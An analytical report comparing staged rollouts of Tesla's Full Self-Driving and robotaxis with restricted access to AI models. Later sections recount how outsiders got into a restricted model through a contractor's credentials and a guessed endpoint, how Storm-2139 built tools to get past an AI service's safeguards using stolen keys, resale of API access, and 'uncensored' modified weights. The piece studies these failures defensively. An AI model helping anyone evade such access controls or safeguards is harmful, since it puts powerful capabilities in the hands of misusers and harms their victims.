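Anthropic could get better evidence from its free scanning service for open-source projects, which launched in October. It could scan projects of similar importance in random order and compare attacks on the early and late groups. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose attackers exploit 0.45% of the flaws in the late group, the rate VulnCheck found, and early scanning halves that. With 5,000 flaws in each group, Anthropic would expect about 23 exploited flaws in the late group and 11 in the early group,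 which is barely enough to rule out chance.

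## Evidence from driver assistance and robotaxis

Carmakers have put the same access limits on driving software, and crashes are much easier to count than exploited software flaws. Tesla has the longest record. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways, but it is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla gave the first test version to a few customers in October 2020. It has since limited access by price, driving record and attentiveness, and by releasing the software in batches. It no longer uses driving records or batches.

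### What Tesla charged

Tesla sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) as an option years before it could handle city streets. Teslarati reports that when the limited test version came out, Elon Musk announced that the price would rise by about $2,000 because of the release. The option cost $12,000 by early 2022 (The Drive, *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*) and peaked at $15,000 later that year (Tesla North, *Last Call*, 2026). From July 2021, owners could also subscribe for $199 a month, or $99 if they already had a mid-level package (Tesla North, *Tesla Launches Full Self-Driving Subscriptions in the United States*, 2021). In April 2024, Tesla cut the purchase price from $12,000 to $8,000 and the standard subscription to $99 a month (Nedelea, *Tesla Drops Full Self-Driving Price From $12,000 To $8,000*, 2024).

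Musk justified the price increases by what the software could do, not by how dangerous it was. The $15,000 price limited access to people who could afford it, and they weren't necessarily better at supervising a self-driving car.

Selling the option in advance also gave Tesla a reason to widen access, because it couldn't count all of buyers' money as revenue until it delivered the main feature. Fortune (2022) reported that a wide release might let Tesla count up to $1 billion more. Tesla recorded $324 million of it in the last quarter of 2022, when it opened FSD to every buyer in North America. OpenAI avoids this pressure because paying for Daybreak doesn't guarantee access.

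### The Safety Score

In September 2021 Tesla added a button with which owners could request the test version, and began to score the driving of those who pressed it. MotorBiscuit describes the entry requirements at the time as a $10,000 fee and a record of safe driving. The Safety Score had five inputs:

- *w*, the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles
- *b*, the percentage of braking that was hard, meaning that the car lost more than 6.7 mph in a second
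- *t*, the percentage of turning that was sharp
- *f*, the percentage of time spent too close to the car in front, out of all the time spent fairly close behind one at over 50 mph
- *d*, which was 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, had shut itself off because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and 0 otherwise

Tesla published the formula. With the numbers rounded, the first version was

predicted collisions per million miles = 0.683 × 1.0145^*w* × 1.127^*b* × 1.020^*t* × 1.0014^*f* × 1.318^*d*

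score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions per million miles

A driver with zeros throughout scored 100. A score of 80 meant about 1.57 predicted collisions per million miles, 2.3 times as many.

The score mostly measured the wrong skill. Someone testing FSD has to supervise a machine, but four of the five inputs measured how smoothly a person drives without one. The fifth input concerned supervision but carried little weight. A driver with an otherwise perfect record scored about 95 after Autopilot locked them out for inattention, while a driver who braked hard 3% of the time scored about 93.

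The score was also easy to game. Tesla averaged the daily scores by mileage, so a long, quiet motorway drive could make up for a bad day in town. Miles on Autopilot counted towards the average, but Autopilot's braking and turning did not, so owners could raise their scores by using it. The score was meant to select careful drivers, but some owners described going through yellow lights because stopping would have registered as hard braking. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, warned that the score could encourage this kind of driving.

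### Batches and suspensions

On 11 October 2021, Tesla gave access to the first batch under the new system, about 1,000 owners with a perfect score of 100. It then lowered the required score in steps, reaching 80 by September 2022, when about 160,000 people had access. By the original formula, Tesla expected the drivers admitted in the last step to crash more than twice as often as the first batch. On 24 November 2022, Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought FSD could have it on request, whatever their score.

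Tesla published no crash rate or other result that it had to meet before lowering the required score. The batches kept early exposure small, which turned out to be useful, but the company decided when to enlarge them and gave outsiders no way to check the decision.

Tesla's practice of suspending inattentive drivers has lasted longer. A cabin camera monitors the driver, and the car checks for hands on the wheel. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, FSD switches off and the driver gets a strike. In March 2021, when the programme had about 2,000 owners, Musk said Tesla had removed some who did not pay enough attention. Under later rules, Tesla suspends a driver from FSD for about a week after five strikes, or after three if the car has no cabin camera.

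Camera monitoring of drivers is the best targeted of Tesla's limits. It measures the behaviour that makes FSD dangerous while the person is using the system, and it treats rich drivers the same as others. It can't help with a fault that gives an attentive driver no time to react. Tesla also decides how strict the monitoring is, and stricter monitoring annoys paying customers.

### Thirty-one times as many cars in sixteen months

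The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, publishes a record of every recall. Recalls can cover software faults, even those fixed by a download, so these records show how many cars had Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) when someone found a problem.

| Date | Cars | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 11,728 | False collision warnings and emergency braking | Customers' reports |
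| January–February 2022 | 53,822 | Rolling through all-way stops | NHTSA's questions to Tesla |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | Four kinds of traffic violation | NHTSA's own tests |
| October 2024 | 2,410,002 | Failure to notice poor visibility | Crash reports |
| October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Running red lights, entering the wrong lane | Complaints, crash reports and the press |
| March 2026 | 3,203,754 | Failure to notice poor visibility | The 2024 investigation, upgraded |

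The first three rows are recalls and the last three are investigations. The investigations cover every car equipped with FSD, whether or not its owner uses it, so the jump after 2023 partly reflects a change in what NHTSA counted. The recall figures are closer to the number of cars running the test software, and they grew 31-fold between October 2021 and February 2023.

### What the early stages caught

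NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla wrote and later amended, shows a staged rollout working well. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to its testers. A communication fault between two chips, which arose when a car woke from a low-power mode, made some cars misjudge other vehicles' speed and brake for no reason. Reports arrived the next morning, and within hours Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others it restored older software or temporarily switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault, and on Monday morning Tesla began sending out a repair. By 29 October all but 17 of the cars had the repair, according to the first version of the filing.

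Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 cars and knew of no crashes. At the same rate, a release to the February 2023 fleet of 362,758 cars would have produced about 1,200 reports, and some of those cars would probably have had another vehicle close behind when they braked. A first stage of 1,000 cars would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one report. A small stage would have been well suited to catching this fault because it was common, obvious to the driver and quick to appear.

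### What they missed

The next recall concerned a feature Tesla had introduced deliberately. "Rolling stop" let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla introduced the feature on 20 October 2020 and agreed to disable it in January 2022, the day after its second meeting with NHTSA on the subject. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Musk as saying that "there were no safety issues".

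Musk may have been right about the risk of rolling through stop signs, since Tesla knew of no crashes and many people do it themselves. But the staged rollout could not have caught this behavior, because Tesla ran the rollout and didn't consider the behavior a fault. Any company that runs its own rollout will miss faults in the same way.

In January 2023, two months after Tesla opened FSD to all North American buyers, NHTSA asked for a recall over four more driving behaviors. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists crossing some junctions on a yellow light that was about to change, stopping too briefly at some stop signs, adjusting badly to changes in the speed limit, and driving straight through from some turn-only lanes. Michigan Public (2023) reports that NHTSA found these behaviors in its own tests. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. The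 company had identified 18 warranty claims that might have been related, the oldest from May 2019, and knew of no injuries.

A regulator's test drivers could therefore still find these behaviours after more than two years of staged release. At least one of the behaviours also seems to have continued after the repair. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) includes 11 reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from through lanes.

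### Investigations up to late 2026

That investigation began in October 2025 with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In several incidents, cars entered the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, against a red light, and Tesla has since taken action there. By December NHTSA had 80 reports, 62 of them from drivers, according to EVMagz.

The investigation into crashes in poor visibility shows how slowly a rare fault can surface. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone, with software that was supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscured their view. On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla submitted its report of the crash seven months later and started work on an improvement the next day. By March 2026 the agency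 had linked nine crashes to the problem, and Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of them. Tesla also told NHTSA about gaps in its data, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has since turned to what drivers believe about the system. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements. One was a video, shared by Musk, in which a driver makes an espresso and leans back out of reach of the steering wheel. In another, a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The agency also asked why, in 2024, Tesla had changed the warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. Suspending drivers for inattention does less good if the company's chief executive tells them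 they can look away. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August.

On the same day in July, however, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars because it had found little hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports.

Several fatal Tesla crashes came to light in the autumn. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a Tesla that crossed into the opposite side of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more. Tesla reported that Autopilot or FSD was on in each case, which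 doesn't prove that either caused the crash. Outsiders can't determine whether either did because the public versions of the records are redacted.

### What a driver needs today

Since 14 February 2026, Tesla has sold FSD in the United States only by subscription, and its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* page gives the price as $99 a month. A new customer needs a compatible car and a means of payment, but does not need a Safety Score. The $15,000 a buyer paid in 2022 would cover more than 12 years at this rate. Musk has said the price will rise as the software improves (Asianet Newsable), so Tesla still ties the price to the software's value.

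Tesla has also reduced what drivers get without paying for FSD. The Next Web's *Tesla's self-driving software is selling faster than ever* reports that Tesla has discontinued basic Autopilot, so new cars come with only adaptive cruise control unless the buyer adds FSD. By mid-2026, more than 55% of new Teslas in North America came with a subscription, according to a shareholder update quoted by EVwire.

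Stumpf's *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* reports 1.48 million subscribers, up 200,000 in a quarter, and revenue of more than $65 million a month. At $99 a month each, about 660,000 subscribers would produce that revenue, so the total probably includes many people who bought FSD outright. Part of Musk's pay depends on reaching 10 million active subscriptions (Bloomberg, *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model*, 2026). Reaching that target at 200,000 a quarter would take more than ten years, so he has a strong personal reason to remove obstacles for new users.

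### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, twelve and a half years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

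Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts with each major software update.

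A company with millions of customers can collect the miles quickly. In one of the posts that NHTSA asked about, Tesla boasted that its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace they pass 275 million miles in 32 hours. But that total includes many miles driven by a person. Even with FSD on, someone is supervising, so a good safety record reflects the driver and the software together and can't show how the software would do alone. A company can quickly get enough evidence about deaths only by exposing the public to the software before it knows how safe the software is.

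Others also need to be able to check the evidence. In a letter of 16 June, Senator Markey cited a Reuters investigation and called the data behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those numbers and complete crash reports would allow a much fairer comparison.

### California's permits

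Tesla needed no permit to roll out FSD in stages in the United States, because the law treats a supervised system as an aid to a human driver. Robotaxis face more controls in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days.

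Under rules the DMV proposed in 2025, a company would have to drive 50,000 test miles at each stage before applying for the next. That is too few to show much about safety. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes no more than about 30 times as often as people do. The permits are more useful for the powers they give the state after it issues them.

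**Waymo**, Google's sister company, went through the stages slowly. In Phoenix, Arizona, it began carrying invited riders in 2017 with an employee behind the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020. In San Francisco, it began accepting selected riders in August 2021 and received permission to charge for driverless rides two years later. It dropped its waitlist there in June 2024, after nearly 300,000 people had signed up. The waitlist controlled how many trips the cars made. Waymo didn't have to use it to select careful people, because the riders weren't driving.

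Waymo also publishes its crash data. A 2025 paper by its researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Outsiders can check much of the crash data because Waymo also has to report crashes to NHTSA. The paper provided little evidence about deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 over that distance. Despite its careful rollout, Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, a situation that had become more common as the service spread.

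Cruise, owned by General Motors, got permission for paid driverless service across San Francisco on the same day as Waymo, 10 August 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without safety drivers. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

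California therefore had an outside body that could send a company back to an earlier stage, which none of OpenAI's or Tesla's rollouts had. It suspended Cruise within 22 days of the crash. But it depended on the company for evidence, and might have acted sooner if Cruise had described the whole crash at the start.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, with plans to expand gradually. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab's certification only on the day the service started (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October, the agency began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and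 no crashes.

### China's ban on testing with customers

China has acted most strongly against Tesla's method. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was using driver assistance on a motorway in Anhui province when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, but seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three students. On 16 April, the industry ministry told about 60 car industry representatives that they could no longer test unfinished driver-assistance software on ordinary customers. They would also need approval before sending out certain updates, and could not advertise such systems as "autonomous driving".

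Under such a rule, a carmaker has to rely on employees and hired testers, who cover fewer miles. They would still catch faults like Tesla's braking error, which 1,000 cars would almost certainly have been enough to reveal. They would be more likely to miss a fault that appears only in thick dust or at one junction in Maryland, and it would then reach customers in the finished product unless simulation or the regulator found it first. The rule is fairer to people on the road, who never agreed to take part in a test, and it removes the temptation to call a product unfinished while selling it to everyone. A mandatory minimum of professional testing, followed by a monitored release in stages, would keep most of the benefit of both approaches.

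### From roads to AI services

Staged release works for AI services when the risk resembles a braking fault, as it did with Bing's strange replies in long chats. Ordinary users encountered and reported the problem, and Microsoft could respond remotely within days, much as Tesla had.

Deliberate misuse differs from a hazard like fog because criminals can adapt to safeguards. They may wait until a company has finished its trial and learn which conditions set off a warning. The drivers who gamed the Safety Score only wanted to try some new software, and they found the score's weaknesses within weeks. Applicants to a vetting programme who stand to make millions are likely to try much harder. The programme should therefore give less weight to scores that applicants can practise for, and more to their conduct once they have access, as Tesla does with its strikes.

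Bystanders bear much of the risk in both cases. The pedestrian in Arizona and the women in Grok's pictures had no say in how the technology was used, and a hospital doesn't choose which model an attacker uses. A warning that users must accept before they start, like the one Tesla shows to FSD drivers, doesn't protect bystanders. Limiting access to a few users doesn't protect them either if each user can harm many others.

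AI providers are furthest behind in measuring harm. They know how many requests they answer, which is their equivalent of miles driven, but they have no reliable count of the harm that results. After a crash, the car's computer has a record of whether FSD was on, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which such a system was in use. But when someone steals a database, nothing in it shows which model helped them. Providers could start by counting observable events that are more common than disasters, as road researchers do when they count injuries before deaths. For a vetted cybersecurity programme, a provider might report the number of confirmed attempts to attack a system without permission per million requests, separately for each model and tier. That number would depend on how good the monitoring was, so the provider would also need to publish how many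 planted test attacks it caught.

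## Leaks, resale and false identities

A provider can count misuse in each tier only if it knows who is using the tier, and some people get in without applying. They do this in five main ways, each relying on a failure in a different part of the access limit.

| What fails | How the outsider gets in | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| An insider's discretion | An approved person shares access | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 |
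| A supplier's security | A contractor's systems leave a way in | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| A customer's promise not to resell | An account holder sells access to others | Unofficial resellers |
| The secrecy of a key or password | A thief uses a customer's credentials | Storm-2139, 2024 |
| The identity check | An applicant poses as someone else | Fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns |

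A measure that blocks one of these routes may not block the others. A perfect passport check, for instance, can't stop a customer from leaving an access key in public code.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so someone almost certainly had access. Most other details also come from Bloomberg's reporting, even though many outlets have repeated them.

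The group met in a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that person's credentials along with information from a data leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. Members guessed the online address of Mythos from how Anthropic had set up the addresses of earlier models.

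If this account is right, two access controls failed together. An insider shared access, and the contractor's systems let people with no role in Glasswing reach the model. The system should have checked whether each user was approved for that model and refused anyone who wasn't, even if they had guessed the address correctly.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems or affected its own core systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from journalists. If so, its monitoring either missed the group for two weeks or didn't cover the contractor.

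The group said it had used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) quotes a member saying they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". This account is plausible for hobbyists, who also had reason to avoid requests that might set off an alarm, but nobody outside Anthropic and the group can check it.

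*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. As of late April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

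David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing access, the chance of a leak from a group of 2,000 would be about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in if a random online forum could. He offered no evidence for this, though a foreign intelligence service would be harder to keep out than a group of hobbyists.

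### LLaMA: a leak that nobody could close

Three years earlier, Meta had permanently lost control of a model. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The source was presumably one of the approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but could not delete those that people had already saved.

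Anthropic, by contrast, could end its leak by closing an account or shutting off the contractor's systems. That difference is large even if leaks are equally common. Suppose that approved users leak access five times a year. If they hold the weights, the first leak comes after 73 days on average, and from then on outsiders have the model permanently. If they use a hosted model and the provider closes each leak after two weeks, outsiders get 70 days of access a year. Halving the time it takes to notice a leak would halve that total, but it would not recover leaked weights.

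The LLaMA leak probably brought public access forward by only a few months, since Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2, that July. But people can alter weights as well as copy them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 11,598 "uncensored" models, which people had modified to refuse less. Users had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each. Companies had published many of the original models on purpose, so the LLaMA leak didn't cause all of this, but people can modify any leaked weights in the same way.

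### What resellers sell

Insiders who share access with friends have a reason to keep the group small, because more users mean a greater risk of discovery, but resellers earn more with every new customer. Researchers have measured resale in three ways.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for resellers in published research. They started with 2,113 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 whose code was public. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then searched other code for the resellers' web addresses and eventually found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Many of the researchers using these services worked in places such as China, where the main American providers don't sell access, so a regional ban had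 probably sent ordinary researchers to the resellers too.

Buyers often didn't get what they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services. They asked each model set questions and compared its answers with the typical answers of known models. Eleven failed to match the model they were sold as. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%.

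For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays, services that pass customers' requests to a model provider. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. Customers could pay by card or PayPal, with a minimum deposit of $15 or less. Answers differed noticeably from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

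A low price per token can also be misleading. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to every request. The researchers could follow the account balance at one of the five, which did charge for the extra tokens. Some relays disclose how they work, and Wu and colleagues don't accuse any relay of malice.

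Dishonest resellers make resale a less serious leak, because a criminal who pays for a powerful model may get a weak one. But these two studies tested models on general sale, so they show how easily someone can get round a regional ban, not whether anyone sells vetted access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

The third study, *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found 513 open-source projects that turn free chat products into an API for other software. One project it cites used the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a programming assistant. Of the 513 projects, 93% dated from 2026. Their code contained 1,588 connections to AI services, 304 of which could choose or rotate between accounts, letting a user with several accounts combine their free allowances. Among the 62 services with available terms, 58 already prohibited at least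 one of these practices.

These figures count software rather than users. Interest is concentrated in a few projects, with the ten most popular having 89% of the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. Providers could therefore disrupt much of this activity by blocking them, though people copy the code so freely that replacements would probably follow.

### Stolen keys and false names

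In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had found the keys on public websites. The customers were eligible to use the service, so checking them more carefully would not have helped.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group it calls Storm-2139 divided the work. Creators, the only members who needed much technical skill, built tools for getting past the AI service's safeguards. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often in priced tiers. Users then made images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities.

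Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025, seven months after discovering the thefts, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that one service built on stolen keys had more than 3,500 users, but nobody appears to have verified that number. Microsoft presents the infighting as evidence of deterrence. The lawsuit clearly frightened some members, but only a fall in the use of stolen keys would show that it worked, and Microsoft gave no figures for that.

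More skilled attackers also use other people's AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoy AI servers that the security company left exposed to the internet. Between March and May 2026, three operators hijacked these servers to run offensive tools, including two automated systems for testing ways into networks. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they confirm that some people who can attack networks also look for AI access that nobody can trace to them.

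A false identity is harder to notice than a stolen key, because no real customer would complain about a strange bill. The best-documented examples, the fraudulent accounts used in the distillation campaigns, were not part of any vetting programme. A programme that checks a passport and a live selfie would stop many such accounts, but it would be less effective against a real person applying on someone else's behalf, since every document would be genuine.

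### What the countermeasures cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have added several protections to their vetted programmes, and each one costs legitimate members time, money or privacy.

**Hardware passkeys** protect the login by keeping the private half of a cryptographic key on a physical device. The device proves to the website that it holds the key without revealing it, so there is no password for a thief to steal with a fake login page. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI made these passkeys compulsory for individual members from 1 September 2026. Members without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access. Members must own a compatible device and may be locked out if they lose it. Passkeys also don't prevent a member from logging in and letting someone else use the account.

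**Short-lived keys** limit how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys from them, as it already has in the two higher tiers. It recommends that the customer's software prove its identity and receive temporary credentials instead. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. The criminals who used one stolen key for three weeks would have had a week at most, unless they could steal its replacements too. But a week is long enough for about ten attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the test network. Large companies can automate the changes fairly easily, while a volunteer who maintains one small tool may have to learn a new system to keep it running.

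**Address allowlists** restrict where requests can come from. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on the customer's list, so a stolen key is useless unless the thief can also work through the customer's network. This is inconvenient for staff who travel or work from home, because they have to connect through the company's network first. An allowlist might not have stopped the Mythos group, whose requests may have come from the contractor's own systems.

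Limits on approved users reduce the number of people who could leak access. Red Team members must also use company accounts and devices, and their employer must control outgoing network traffic. A firm with 200 testers has to choose which 75 to approve, and the others may be tempted to borrow a colleague's access.

Data retention is the main protection against sharing by insiders, because two people using one account may ask different things at different hours, and the records can reveal this. But the records also contain clients' unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. The retention requirement keeps some customers out. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support the human review Anthropic requires, so for now only organisations exempt from retention can join the programme there.

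**Removal** makes the other rules enforceable. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion from members who violate its policies, including those who serve customers without approval. The threat of removal should make companies watch their own staff, because the whole team could lose access over one employee's side business. But a mistaken removal could stop a security team's work in the middle of an emergency.

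Short-lived keys and passkeys give the most protection against theft for the least trouble. Neither would have stopped a contractor from sharing access with friends. To prevent that, a provider needs monitoring that covers its suppliers, which seems to have been missing in April.

### The value of a leaky limit

An access limit can keep some of its value after it leaks, depending on who gets through and how much harm they do. The Next Web wrote that the Mythos incident undermined the logic of the restricted release "without entirely defeating it".

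Consider a limit that stops 90% of casual misusers but only 10% of skilled ones. If casual misusers would have done a share *s* of the harm, the share of all harm that the limit prevents is

0.9 × *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *s*

Suppose that misuse would do $10 million of harm a year without the limit, and that the limit costs legitimate users $2 million.

| Share of harm done by casual misusers | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
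|---|---|---|
| 95% | $8.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 12.5% | $2.0 million | None |
| 5% | $1.4 million | −$0.6 million |

Someone who only counted the people stopped would miss this difference. If 950 of 1,000 misusers are casual and 50 are skilled, the limit stops 860 of the 1,000 in every row of the table. It therefore looks 86% effective even in the last row, where it does more harm than good.

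Whether the limit is worthwhile also depends on the total harm. If skilled misusers do 95% of the harm but the total is $50 million, the limit prevents $7 million of harm at a cost of $2 million. A limit that stops few skilled attackers can therefore be worthwhile when each attack is very damaging.

Casual users probably do most of the harm with fake sexual images, so even a limit that some people get around can help a lot, provided casual users have no free alternative like the one xAI left open alongside the Grok paywall. Skilled gangs have done much of the damage with ransomware, but a strong model may change that by supplying the skill that casual misusers lack. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI already helps people with some technical background do things that were once too hard or slow for them. If strong models do supply that skill, casual misusers who get access will do a growing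 share of the harm, and keeping them out will become more valuable, even if the best attackers still get in.

Resale weakens this argument because it lets skilled people sell access to casual misusers, as Storm-2139 did. If half of the casual misusers the limit stopped bought resold access instead, the harm prevented in the first row of the table would fall from $8.6 million to $4.3 million. A provider should therefore pursue a seller with thousands of customers before a hobbyist with a borrowed login.

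By this standard, the known Mythos leak did little damage to Project Glasswing. If the reports are accurate, a handful of curious people gained access while everyone else outside the programme remained shut out. It would have been much worse if one of them had sold access or the group had obtained the weights.

Restricting access to a model can be worse than not restricting it if the model leaks and defenders trust the restriction too much. A company that delays a security fix for a month because it believes attackers don't have Mythos is in danger if one of them does. When access leaks, the provider should quickly tell its partners whether it has closed the leak and whether anyone used the model for hacking. Anthropic had not confirmed either by late April.

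## Who is left out, and who should decide

An access limit can fail by letting in people like the Mythos hobbyists, but it also shuts out honest people, usually in far greater numbers. Who loses out depends on the type of limit. A price favours people with money, a queue favours those who hear about it early and have time to apply, and vetting favours large organisations with good records.

### Price or equal shares

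Economists have long argued about whether a price or an equal ration does more to get a scarce good to the people who need it. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity…*, worked out the answer for a simple case. At price *p*, each customer buys

*x* = *A* − *B* × *λ* × *p* + *ε*

units. *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. *ε* is how much more or less this customer needs than the average one. *λ* is how much a dollar matters to the customer, so it is high for the poor. The average of *ε* is 0 and the average of *λ* is 1. Under rationing, everyone gets the same amount instead. The price beats the ration at meeting need by

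(V[*ε*] − *B*² × *p*² × V[*λ*]) / 2*B*

where V is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between people. A price therefore does better when purchases depend more on need than on wealth, and a ration does better when they depend more on wealth.

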